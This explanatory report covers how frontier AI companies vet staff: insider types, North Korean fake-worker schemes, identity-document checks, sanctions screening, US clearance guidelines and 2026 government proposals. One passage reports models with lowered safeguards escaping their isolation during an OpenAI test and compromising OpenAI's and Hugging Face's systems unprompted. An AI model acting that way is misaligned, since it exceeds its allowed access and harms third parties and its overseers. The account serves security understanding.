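# Vetting staff for access to sensitive AI systems: what it can establish and what the law allows

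## What is being protected, and what vetting is

Vetting means checking a person's identity, history and ties to decide whether to give them access or let them keep it. Governments have long vetted the people who handle state secrets. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now vet staff too, because some of their employees can reach things that a foreign intelligence service or a competitor would try hard to get. Frank Cilluffo, a former US homeland security official, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that anyone at China's Ministry of State Security today would be "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). The White House has told national security agencies to help protect American AI, but as of that hearing it had not created a dedicated counterintelligence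 framework for AI, as it had for quantum research. Developers therefore largely decide for themselves how closely to check their staff, within the limits of employment, privacy and export-control law.

### What each kind of access permits

An employee who uses a released model through the ordinary product can do roughly what any customer can. The developer accepted that risk when it put the model on sale, so vetting people for this access would protect almost nothing. The same is true of a model that its developer has published in full for anyone to download. The research organisation RAND (2024) pointed out in its study of securing AI models against theft that guarding particular copies of such a model has no further value.

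Staff at the leading companies also work every day with unreleased models stronger than anything on sale. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had built two successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model. The more capable one, which the company calls Model 2, was already in heavy internal use for writing software and automating engineering work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). An employee with a private agenda could use such a model to look for flaws in other people's software before anyone outside knew that a system of that strength existed. The company can limit the harm because it controls access to the model, so it can log the employee's requests and close the account.

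An employer cannot take back what an employee has learned. Training code, the design of a model (its architecture) and the many small discoveries that make training cheaper or better are what a rival most lacks. According to Defense One, they let a foreign competitor close a technical gap without paying for the work or waiting for it. They are also hard to guard. RAND notes that an architecture is so little information that it can leave the building "in the mind of an engineer", and that many people need to know it, from the researchers who improve a model to the engineers who make it run efficiently.

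Before release, developers also test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer networks. The record of a successful test may itself be dangerous, because it can include a working attack or a prompt that gets past a model's refusals. In early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that the companies had not made public. They judged that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public but recommended a faster move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, as Johnson reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026). Findings like these can be written down in a document, and someone who copies it doesn't need the model or the data centre that produced them.

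Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. RAND singled them out because they are the product of everything expensive about building a model: the data, the computing power and the research. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The stolen copy runs without restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall it. By 2024, RAND could point to one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had permanently leaked.

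The last kind of access is the ability to lower a model's safeguards, which is easy to overlook because nothing leaves the company. Developers surround their models with trained refusals, filters that block dangerous requests, and sealed environments that confine a model under test. Some employees must be able to lower these safeguards, because otherwise a test of a model's hacking ability would mostly measure the safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal cybersecurity test in which models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. This was an accident and is not direct evidence about disloyal staff, but an employee who wanted such a result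 would start with the same reduced safeguards and could choose the victim.

One person often holds several of these kinds of access at once, and tends to gain more over time because companies forget to cancel old permissions when people change roles. Security specialists call this buildup privilege creep. It is one reason to group roles into access tiers, so that roles in the same tier carry the same level of possible harm and therefore need the same level of vetting.

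US export law sorts access by a different principle, the recipient's legal status. Under this law, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylee. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, even to a colleague in the same office, is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's country.

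### Who misuses access

*How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". Paul Martin once ran the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer researches AI and security at the Alan Turing Institute. Their paper is mainly about AI systems that might act against the organisations using them, but it builds on what practitioners have learned from human cases. Those cases differ in how deliberate the harm is, how far an outside party directs it, how well the insider hides it, how much access the insider has, and whether the insider formed the intention before or after joining.

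These differences separate insiders into rough types. A planted insider takes the job to betray it, under a real or false name. A recruited insider joins in good faith and changes sides later. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (2026), said that an approach rarely opens with a request for secrets. It may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, and the relationship moves unusually fast. A coerced insider acts under threat. A self-motivated insider has no handler and acts out of grievance, conviction or a wish for money. Careless insiders cause harm without meaning to, and the usual vetting tools reveal little about them. Real cases can be hard to classify, including that of the OpenAI engineer whom US authorities arrested in autumn 2026 over a listening device in a conference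 room.

Martin and Mercer consider insiders directed by a capable outside party, such as a hostile state, the most dangerous. They also report that most known insiders turned only after they had joined, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. This matters for vetting because a check at hiring cannot uncover an intention that does not yet exist. But the finding rests on known cases, and Martin and Mercer warn that the best insiders may never be found. A trained infiltrator is presumably better at hiding than an employee with a grudge, so planted insiders may make up a larger share of all insiders than of known ones.

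### Vetting, access control and monitoring

Companies often mention vetting alongside access control and monitoring, but these defences do different things. Access control determines what an account can reach. Monitoring tracks what people do with the access they have. Vetting assesses whether a person should have access in the first place.

All three can help protect model weights. Most jobs involving the weights do not require reading them in full, so a company can make staff work through an interface that resists copying. The files also run to terabytes, which according to RAND makes an unauthorised transfer easier to notice or block. Neither defence protects an architecture that an engineer remembers. The company must therefore rely much more on its judgment of the engineers who know it, and it must judge far more people than it does for weights.

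The technical defences may not be in place either. RAND's study sets out five levels of security and lists copy-resistant interfaces under the third. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the Financial Times reported in December 2026 on security reviews that put both companies at or just below that level. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places them below it. The reviews were concerned with state hackers, and vetting does not help against them, because an intruder who steals an employee's password gets that employee's access without being vetted. Technical defences also depend on vetting, since access controls are never fully secure, in Martin and Mercer's view, and a determined insider can usually find a way around them.

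Martin and Mercer divide personnel security into three categories. Pre-trust measures come before an organisation decides to trust someone. They include examining identity documents, searching official records for past crimes, confirming education and work history, and in some cases looking for heavy debts, psychological vulnerabilities or known links to hostile groups. In-trust measures apply once the person has access, and include confidential channels for colleagues to raise concerns, software that flags unusual behaviour on a network, and tools that detect data leaving the organisation. The third category, which they call foundations, underlies both and includes governance and workplace culture. Vetting, in the sense used here, begins as a pre-trust measure and continues as an in-trust one whenever an employer repeats its checks on people who already have access.

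### Three questions a check may answer

A vetting process usually tries to determine whether a person is who they say they are, what they have done, and what they will do, and then gives a single verdict. That verdict hides how much the answers to these questions differ in quality.

The question of who someone is has a right answer at the time an employer asks it. In principle, the employer can check whether a passport is genuine by comparing it with the issuing authority's record, though mistakes and clever forgeries happen. Checking identity has become a practical concern for AI companies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing with the US securities regulator before its stock-market listing in November 2026, wrote of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and said it expected more of them.

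A person's history is also a matter of fact, but a checker sees only the parts that somebody recorded and that the checker may lawfully consult. A conviction leaves a record, but a theft that an earlier employer settled quietly may not, and years spent in a country that does not answer inquiries can stay blank. A clean history check means that a search of certain records found nothing, and there may still be something those records don't show.

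Answering the third question requires a prediction about how the person will behave. Martin and Mercer write that personnel security practitioners are "still struggling to identify valid and reliable diagnostic predictors" of insider risk. The most practitioners can say about personality is that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk of harmful behaviour. Because the risk is small to begin with, a slight increase is a poor reason to refuse someone a job. Debts and relatives abroad also belong under this question. An employer can establish them as facts about the person's history, but they matter only because of a guess about how the person would behave if pressured.

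Confidence therefore falls from the first question to the third, but the employer cares most about the third. A company that guards model weights cares about an applicant's name and past mainly for what they suggest about the next few years. Different kinds of insider also fail different questions. A planted agent with forged papers may fail the first. An agent who applies under a real name, with real degrees and no convictions, passes the first two without lying, and so does an honest recruit whom someone approaches three years later.

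### What developers disclose

Public information on how AI companies vet their staff comes mostly from short statements and from press reports based on unnamed sources. Anthropic told the Financial Times in November 2026 that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. According to the same report, which Constantin summarises, former US intelligence personnel now fill "internal risk" posts at the company to monitor its employees. In its filing with the regulator, the company also warns that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join.

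In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. It has also hired from the CIA. Parts of its offices are behind turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta's Superintelligence Lab is in a Menlo Park building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These access controls show that the companies take the threat seriously, but not how they decide whom to admit.

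Hiring figures also support this. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work between January and mid-November 2026, after 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, and OpenAI's count rose from nine in 2025 to 22. Ma cites these numbers from the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs, as reported by Reuters, and puts most salaries between $200,000 and $500,000. The figures measure effort and money, but they don't show how many of these people work on vetting rather than tracking outside hackers or protecting executives.

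None of these statements describes which roles a company vets or how deeply, what its checkers look for, how many applicants they reject, or how often they are wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, but it covers misbehaviour by the models. Outsiders have trouble even tracking what the companies have promised. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a critic's charge that Anthropic removed a commitment to strong insider-threat protections from its safety policy without openly acknowledging the change.

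## Checking identity, qualifications and sanctions lists

Constantin quotes Anthropic's warning to investors about job applicants using false identities, which begins, "We have been and expect that we will continue to be targeted". Companies list many possible risks in investor filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning about the future alone would be weak evidence. "We have been" is stronger evidence because it refers to something that had already happened. The sentence doesn't specify how many such people applied, who sent them or whether any got in.

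### The North Korean remote-worker schemes

North Korea is the best-documented source of false applicants. It directs thousands of software workers to take remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names. The state takes 85 to 90 percent of their earnings, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites an estimate that the schemes bring in $800 million a year.

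A typical scheme starts with an American's name, date of birth and Social Security number, which the worker may buy from a broker. According to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*, the Ukrainian broker Oleksandr Didenko sold stolen identities to North Koreans, who used them to get jobs at 40 US companies. He was sentenced to 60 months in prison. Once the worker has applied, interviewed and been hired, the employer ships a laptop to what it believes is the worker's home. A paid helper there plugs it in and either installs remote-access software or attaches a small device that relays keyboard, screen and mouse over the internet. The worker then logs in from abroad, while the connection appears to the employer to come from an American home.

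One helper can support many fraudulent jobs. An Arizona woman named Chapman took part in a scheme that used 68 stolen identities, defrauded 309 US businesses and brought in $17 million, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*. Fortune (2025) reported that she charged the North Koreans $176,850 for her help. In April 2026 the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* described a second network, which Kejia Wang managed from New Jersey. Between 2021 and October 2024 the network used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies, and earned over $5 million. Over ten weeks in early 2024, someone overseas went through the files of one victim, a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and took technical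 data that US arms-export rules control.

The FBI has observed that the schemes now use more laptop farms with fewer machines at each, so that one raid does less damage. The seizures in two sets of raids fit that observation. When agents searched eight locations in the Wang case in October 2024, they found more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices, or about nine per location. In September 2026, agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 devices, fewer than five per home, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026).

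These North Korean workers mostly want wages, but the FBI reports that they almost always take data as well, because most of them have to record their screens to account for their working day. *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, by the security company Recorded Future, describes them recording internal meetings too. Even an engineer who cared only about the salary would therefore leave footage of a frontier developer's code and discussions on a computer outside the developer's control.

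### Documents and faces

To check an applicant's identity, an employer uses a document, the details printed on it and a live view of the applicant. A successful check shows that a real person with those details exists, that the document is genuine, and that the applicant is its rightful holder. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the current US standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines three identity assurance levels. NIST wrote the guidelines for checking people who sign up to online services, and private companies can choose whether to adopt them, but the problem in hiring is much the same.

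| Level | Where the check happens | Documents | Biometric sample kept | Threats it is meant to limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remotely or on site, with or without staff present | One of any accepted grade | Not required | Mass automated sign-ups, invented identities |
| 2 | As level 1 | One fair and one strong, or two strong, or one superior | Not required | Basic forgery, stolen documents, targeted attacks |
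| 3 | On site, with a trained agent | As level 2 | Required | Advanced forgery, theft and deception |

The grades depend on how carefully the issuer checked the holder and how hard the document is to fake. Strong evidence must carry a photograph or another biometric. Superior evidence also holds data that the issuer has digitally signed, as the chip in a modern passport does.

The highest level requires a meeting, in a place and on equipment that the checking organisation controls, but no better documents than level 2. The agent can be in the room or appear by video at the organisation's own kiosk. The organisation also collects and keeps a biometric sample, such as a fingerprint or facial image. It either hands over the person's first login credential face to face or compares the person with the stored sample before issuing it. The sample lets the organisation establish later that the person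 using the access is the person it checked.

Even a check that meets the standard makes mistakes. Temoshok and colleagues let an automated document scanner accept up to one forged document in ten and reject up to one genuine document in ten. They allow face-comparison software to match a stranger to a photograph at most once in 10,000 comparisons, and to fail to recognise the rightful holder at most once in 100. Error rates for any one demographic group may be at most 25 percent higher than the overall rates.

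An impostor can pass the face match, the more accurate test, by forging a driving licence with his own photograph and a victim's name, number and date of birth. Those details match the official record, so only the document scanner, the weaker of the two tests, can detect the forgery. An employer can close this gap by reading a passport chip, since nobody can swap the photograph on it without invalidating the issuer's digital signature, or by comparing the applicant with the photograph in the issuer's records.

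Other impostors alter the video. The FBI has warned of face-swapping software in interviews, according to Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026). A cruder method is to hold a mask or a screen up to the camera. Temoshok and colleagues also describe an injection attack, in which the impostor feeds forged video into the connection behind the camera in place of the real picture. They consider every kind of remote identity check vulnerable to this in some way, including a live call with a trained agent. They require software that looks for virtual cameras and signs of forgery, and they tell agents to make unpredictable requests, such as passing an object in front of the face. These steps make the attack harder but do not rule it out, whereas meeting the applicant in person removes the video link.

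As these defences improve, the North Koreans increasingly hire stand-ins. According to the FBI, they now pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews, verify identities, and give fingerprints or urine samples for drug tests. When a stand-in shows his own passport and face, there is no forgery to detect. The employer identifies him correctly, but someone else will do the work. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning from several governments, recommends in-person interviews but notes that stand-ins now sometimes meet employers in person.

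A single check at hiring, however strict, therefore cannot establish who will be doing the work months later. An employer has to confirm that the same person attends the interview, receives the laptop and does the daily work. It can hand over the laptop in the office and check the new employee against the biometric sample at the same time. If it has to ship equipment, it can compare the delivery address with the identity documents and the claimed residence, since Skadden lists mismatches among the warning signs. The FBI calls its version of this approach "identity in depth" and wants identity checks to continue throughout employment. It also warns that the risk of false positives is unusually high, because many of the signs are individually common among honest remote workers.

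Frontier developers have an advantage here if the staff with the most sensitive access work on site, because a stand-in who comes to the office every day and discusses training runs with colleagues has to be able to do the job. Remote contractors pose a greater risk, particularly if a company gives them accounts on the same internal systems.

### The right to work

US employers must also confirm that each new hire may legally work in the country. The employee chooses which documents to present from an official list, because discrimination law restricts employers from demanding a particular one. The employer examines the documents and signs a form stating that they appear genuine and relate to the person. Many employers then enter the details into E-Verify, a government service that compares them with Social Security and immigration records and reports whether they match.

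E-Verify is good at detecting invented details but poor at detecting stolen ones. If a North Korean worker uses a real citizen's details, the records match and the employer gets a confirmation. The helpers who host laptops can also handle the paperwork. Fortune reported that Chapman filled out identity forms to make workers abroad appear to be in the United States. The FBI says only that E-Verify can "raise friction" for these workers.

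In 2024 the FBI suggested that people consider a "Self-Lock" in E-Verify, which blocks others from using their details to get a job. Only the owner of an identity can lock it, not the employer. The lock protects people who suspect their identity has been stolen, but few victims learn of the theft in time, and someone who has rented out his identity has no reason to lock it.

### Degrees and past employers

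To check qualifications, the employer asks universities and former employers to confirm the degrees, jobs and dates the applicant has claimed. KnowBe4's *FBI Issues Guidance on Thwarting North Korea’s Fraudulent IT Schemes* (2025) summarises FBI advice to contact schools and former employers directly. Direct contact matters because an applicant can supply a forged certificate, a false portfolio website or a friend's telephone number. The Wang network set up shell companies, including Hopana Tech and Independent Lab, to make its workers look like the staff of real American businesses. A checker who rang the number on such a company's website could have reached the conspirators. It is safer to find the contact details independently and to confirm that the company had an office and employees.

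A credential check is only as reliable as the identity check before it. A reply from the real university shows only that someone with that name and date of birth earned the degree. If the applicant has stolen a graduate's identity, the university will truthfully confirm the degree, and the employer may become more confident in the wrong person. Online profiles can mislead employers in the same way, because North Korean workers pay to use other people's professional networking accounts, which the FBI says often contain years of genuine activity.

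A checker has more evidence to examine when the candidate is a researcher. Someone who claims five years of work on machine learning usually has co-authors, a supervisor and colleagues who have met them, and an interviewer can ask those people to describe the work or join a call. This is presumably much harder to fake than a diploma. Technical questions help less than they used to, because Recorded Future found workers reading AI-generated answers aloud in interviews, sometimes word for word. If a contractor has a short work history and no publications, the checker has little to examine beyond the documents.

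### Restricted-party lists

The US government publishes lists of people and organisations that Americans may not deal with, or may deal with only under conditions. The Treasury Department lists those under financial sanctions, and the Commerce Department lists those to whom it restricts exports. A company generally may not employ someone whose assets the Treasury has blocked, while an entry on a Commerce list may restrict only the technology the company can share with that person. Employers usually screen applicants with software that compares a name with every entry and alias and returns similar entries, often with a score.

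The software has to look for similar names because exact matching would miss too many people, especially those whose names come from other writing systems. The Justice Department's list of people it still wants in the Wang case shows why, although it is not a sanctions list. The department spells 刘恩嘉 as Liu Enchia and 劉孟婷 as Liu Menting, where the standard mainland Chinese spellings are Liu Enjia and Liu Mengting. It lists a suspected worker as Song Min Kim, also known as Chengmin Jin. These are probably the Korean and Mandarin readings of the same characters, but comparing spellings would not connect them without the recorded alias.

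Arabic and Russian names have several accepted spellings, and forms differ in which name they put first. A looser search catches more of these variants but also flags more innocent people. Writing names in Latin letters causes further false matches because different names can look identical. The names 张伟 and 章威 share no character, yet both become Zhang Wei. Since very few people on a sanctions list apply for jobs at AI companies under their own names, almost every match is false, and most of the resulting delay falls on people with common Chinese, Korean or Arabic names.

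A surname alone is not enough to confirm a match, so a reviewer compares the whole list entry with what the employer knows about the applicant, starting with the full name, ideally in the original script, then date and place of birth, passport number and past addresses. A clear conflict, such as a thirty-year difference in age, rules out the match, and the reviewer records the reason so that the applicant doesn't have to be cleared again at the next screening. If the entry has too little detail to decide, the employer can ask the applicant for what is missing. If several details agree, the employer should pause the hire and ask the agency that maintains the list.

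Sanctions list screening fails against anyone who uses another name, so it is nearly useless against the North Korean schemes. The employer screens the American whose identity was stolen, finds no match and pays the North Korean worker, although the payment may break sanctions law. Some companies have therefore tried screening against lists of names that North Korean workers have used. The FBI advises against relying on these lists because they can block qualified applicants and because many of the names belong to victims of identity theft, whom employers may then reject.

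### Genuine people

The American helpers in these cases could probably have passed every check described here. Matthew Knoot of Nashville and Erick Prince of New York each received 18 months in prison for hosting laptops, the seventh and eighth such sentences in five months, according to the Justice Department. Both are US nationals who could have applied for a job with their own documents, as could Kejia Wang. An employer checking Wang's passport and diploma would not have learned that he had a former classmate he knew to be North Korean, or that he would travel to China twice in 2023 to meet people about the scheme.

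Most hostile states do not depend on false identities to get someone into a company. The FBI knows of no country except North Korea that has used national resources to send teams of workers into Western companies through elaborate employment fraud. Other services can use people whose papers are genuine, and an employer cannot learn their intentions from proof of identity. The FBI reports that North Korean recruiters look for Americans under financial stress. An employer would learn of that stress only through a background investigation into the person's circumstances.

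## Government background investigations and their use for AI staff

In a background investigation, an investigator looks into a person's debts, relatives, past jobs and habits, and talks to people who know them. The US government runs the most developed system of this kind, mainly to decide who gets a security clearance. A clearance lets someone see classified information, which officials have marked for protection because its release could damage national security. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes three levels of classified information, based on the harm that disclosure could cause: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret.

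In 2026 the White House, the National Security Agency (NSA) and a panel of security experts each proposed ways to use parts of the government's clearance system to vet the staff of AI companies. The government built that system around classified information. Most of what AI companies guard is valuable and some of it is dangerous, but little of it is classified.

### From the job to the decision

The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, require every agency to start by rating each position for risk and sensitivity, which determines how deep the investigation goes. A position can count as sensitive even if its holder never sees classified information, as long as the holder could do material harm to national security. Many jobs at a frontier developer would meet that test, but the definition covers only positions in a federal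 agency or in support of one.

Walsh and colleagues explain that an agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor anyone applying for a clearance, and that the applicant's duties must require classified information. A frontier developer therefore needs classified government work to get clearances, and only the employees who do that work qualify. It cannot get clearances for the team that handles its model weights simply because the weights are valuable.

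The sponsored applicant receives a conditional job offer and fills in a long questionnaire, which for a clearance covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign travel, finances, drug use and arrests. Some applicants also give fingerprints. The agency then runs quick checks on credit, identity and citizenship, and searches federal financial and law-enforcement databases. At this point some agencies grant an interim clearance, which they can withdraw at any time. An investigator then compares the applicant's answers with records and, where the job requires it, interviews the applicant, their references and other contacts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out more than 95 percent of these investigations.

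The investigator's file goes to an adjudicator, a trained official who decides from the facts in it whether the person is eligible for access. Some agencies also require a medical examination or a polygraph test, though the accuracy of polygraphs is disputed. A person found eligible still needs a specific reason to see each set of information. The government also enrols them in continuous vetting, which runs automated record checks for as long as they hold the clearance.

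All this can take months. The investigating agency hopes software will shorten the wait. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that one of its officials described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then bring them to a human. Software can read a credit report in seconds, but investigators still have to wait for people such as former landlords to return their calls, so the deepest investigations will probably speed up least.

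### The 13 guidelines

Adjudicators across the government apply one set of criteria, the 13 *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*. The Director of National Intelligence issued them, as Security Executive Agent, in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which took effect in June 2017.

| Guideline | Subject | What typically raises a concern |
|---|---|---|
| A | Allegiance to the United States | Support for espionage, sabotage, terrorism or violent overthrow |
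| B | Foreign influence | Relatives, contacts or property abroad that a foreign power could exploit |
| C | Foreign preference | Acting in another country's interests, hiding a foreign passport |
| D | Sexual behaviour | Crimes, or conduct that exposes the person to blackmail |
| E | Personal conduct | Lying or refusing to cooperate during vetting, a pattern of breaking rules |
| F | Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, unfiled tax returns, unexplained wealth |
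| G | Alcohol consumption | Drunk driving, drinking at work |
| H | Drug involvement and substance misuse | Illegal drugs, misuse of prescription medicines |
| I | Psychological conditions | A condition that impairs judgment or reliability |
| J | Criminal conduct | Offences, even without a conviction |
| K | Handling protected information | Leaks, careless storage, copying files without permission |
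| L | Outside activities | Work for a foreign government or company |
| M | Use of information technology | Breaking into systems, getting around access controls |

The guidelines differ in how useful they would be to an AI company. Guidelines K and M concern behaviour at work, and K extends to a private company's confidential information, so a past employer may know something relevant. Guideline A gives an investigator little to look for in an ordinary applicant, because it states that "There is no positive test for allegiance", only signs of its absence. Guidelines D, G, H and I cover matters that a private employer often cannot lawfully ask about.

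The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* apply the criteria not only to documents but also to special nuclear material, which includes plutonium and enriched uranium. Someone who wanted to extend clearances to model weights could cite this as a precedent for vetting people because they have access to something dangerous. However, Congress brought nuclear material under federal control by statute, and it has passed no equivalent for weights.

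### An engineer in debt

An adjudicator does not count failed guidelines. SEAD 4 calls for a "whole-person" judgment, in which the adjudicator considers all reliable information about someone, favourable and unfavourable, and then decides whether they are an acceptable risk. Nine factors guide the weighing:

- how serious the conduct was
- the circumstances around it
- how often and how recently it happened
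- the person's age and maturity at the time
- whether they took part voluntarily
- whether they have changed since
- their motive
- whether someone could use the matter to pressure them
- how likely it is to happen again

Suppose a machine-learning engineer needs a Secret clearance for a defence contract and her credit report shows $48,000 in overdue card and hospital bills. Guideline F treats this as a concern because unpaid debts can be a sign of poor judgment and because a person who badly needs money is easier to bribe. The size of the debt and how recent the problem is also count against her.

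The adjudicator then looks at how the debt arose and what she did about it. She fell behind after a layoff and an operation, neither of which she chose. She contacted her creditors before anyone from the government asked, went to a debt counsellor and agreed to pay $900 a month. Her bank statements show 14 payments, totalling $12,600. Each of these facts matches a mitigating condition in Guideline F. She also listed every debt on her questionnaire, so nobody can threaten to reveal them to her employer. An adjudicator would have good grounds to approve her, perhaps with a warning that new arrears could lead to the loss of her clearance.

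Small changes to her case could reverse the result. If she had left the debts off the form, she would also have a problem under Guideline E, because SEAD 4 treats a deliberate falsehood as a possible predictor of how someone will handle secrets. If she had started paying only after an investigator called, the payments would be weaker evidence of character. If an uncle abroad had paid the debt for her, the adjudicator would want to know what he expected in return.

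When a concern is serious enough to justify refusal but the agency can manage the risk, the adjudicator may recommend approval with conditions, such as submitting regular financial statements. An AI company could do the same, for example by giving a new employee access to training code but not to the weights while a question about them is unresolved.

No amount of debt leads automatically to refusal, so two adjudicators could decide the engineer's case differently. Walsh and colleagues note that one agency may accept a risk that another would not. If the adjudicator remains unsure, "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security". Under that rule, the government knowingly turns away some trustworthy people. It can accept this when many candidates could do the job, but each mistaken refusal would do more harm to a company competing for a few hundred specialists.

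### What a private employer cannot see or compel

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) contrast clearance investigations with standard commercial checks, which typically cover only criminal records and past employment. They argue that commercial checks cannot reveal financial vulnerability to blackmail, problematic contacts with foreign intelligence services, or susceptibility to coercion. This slightly overstates the limits on financial checks, since employers can often buy an applicant's credit report with the applicant's consent, but the other gaps are harder to close.

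The largest difference between government and private vetting is in access to what intelligence agencies already know. If the FBI has seen an applicant meet a foreign intelligence officer, an adjudicator may take that into account under SEAD 4, whether or not the report is classified. A private employer has no right to see the report. The government also checks for suspicious financial activity, which banks report to the Treasury in confidence.

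Commercial checkers and government investigators both have trouble getting reliable foreign records. A commercial checker depends on what a court or university abroad is willing to release. A US agency can also ask an allied government for help, but a hostile government has no reason to answer honestly. For an applicant who grew up in a hostile country, the US agency's advantage is therefore mostly access to what US intelligence services have collected. Finding nothing in those records is reassuring only to the extent that the services would have noticed a problem.

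The government can also put more pressure on people to answer than a private company can. Lying on its questionnaire can be a federal crime, and deliberately refusing to cooperate counts against the applicant. Federal law requires state and local police to provide criminal history records for clearance investigations. An applicant who lies to a private company risks losing the job but usually not prosecution, and a former employer can choose to confirm only dates of employment.

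*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states, describes five levels of staff sensitivity, with baseline checks at the lowest and interviews with the employee and their references at the top two. It calls this the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of a government programme, but acknowledges that companies may need classified contracts, information-sharing agreements or new legislation to defend against the threats it addresses. Better interviewing can make up for some of the difference between company vetting and a government clearance, but it cannot give a company access to intelligence files.

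### The proposals of 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) is mainly about how the military and the intelligence agencies should adopt AI, but section 4(c) concerns the protection of AI companies. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, by early October. The help they may offer includes "assisting with personnel vetting", threat intelligence and joint security exercises. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, a law firm's analysis, describes the effort as voluntary. The memorandum does not specify whom the agencies would check, which records they would search or what they would tell the company.

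There is little public evidence of progress. On 8 December 2026 the NSA announced that it was working with AI labs against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The passages that Lotz quotes do not mention background checks. Staff may benefit from such cooperation in other ways, for example if the NSA warns a company that a recruiter works for a foreign service.

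Gekker and colleagues describe two ways the government could help with vetting. It could extend the full clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or it could run a narrower investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. The narrower check would be faster and could cover people who are not eligible for a clearance. But if an agency advised against someone after such a check and could not explain why, the company would have to choose between ignoring the warning and taking adverse action, such as withdrawing a job offer, on grounds it could not examine or defend.

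Their paper also makes the most systematic attempt to rank this idea against other security measures. The researchers interviewed experts, then had 14 workshop participants from industry, government and civil society score a list of priorities. Seven more experts rated how hard each would be to carry out. Adapting government background checks for staff with sensitive access came tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not make the top ten for importance. "Cost" here means effort and difficulty more than money, and a measure scored higher if few people were already working on it. The ranking therefore suggests that the experts saw the checks as a neglected and workable improvement rather than one of the strongest defences. So few people took part in the scoring that replacing one or two of them could have moved the measure into or out of the top ten. Several of the researchers disclose that they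 work for a company that sells AI security testing, but this has little bearing on background checks, which the company does not sell.

Gekker and colleagues cite two cases as evidence of need: the North Korean applicants, and a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. Both cases show that ordinary checks miss people, but they don't show that a clearance investigation would have caught them. The engineer joined Google in 2019 and, according to prosecutors, began copying files in 2022, so even a thorough investigation at hiring might have found nothing.

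The NSA may require government clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, two unnamed sources told Reuters (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). It may also demand to see significant code-breaking findings first and limit what commercial users can do. The proposals reflect growing concern about AI's ability to find weaknesses in encryption. Axios reported that AI labs had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption (Constantin, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, 2026). The Reuters sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request.

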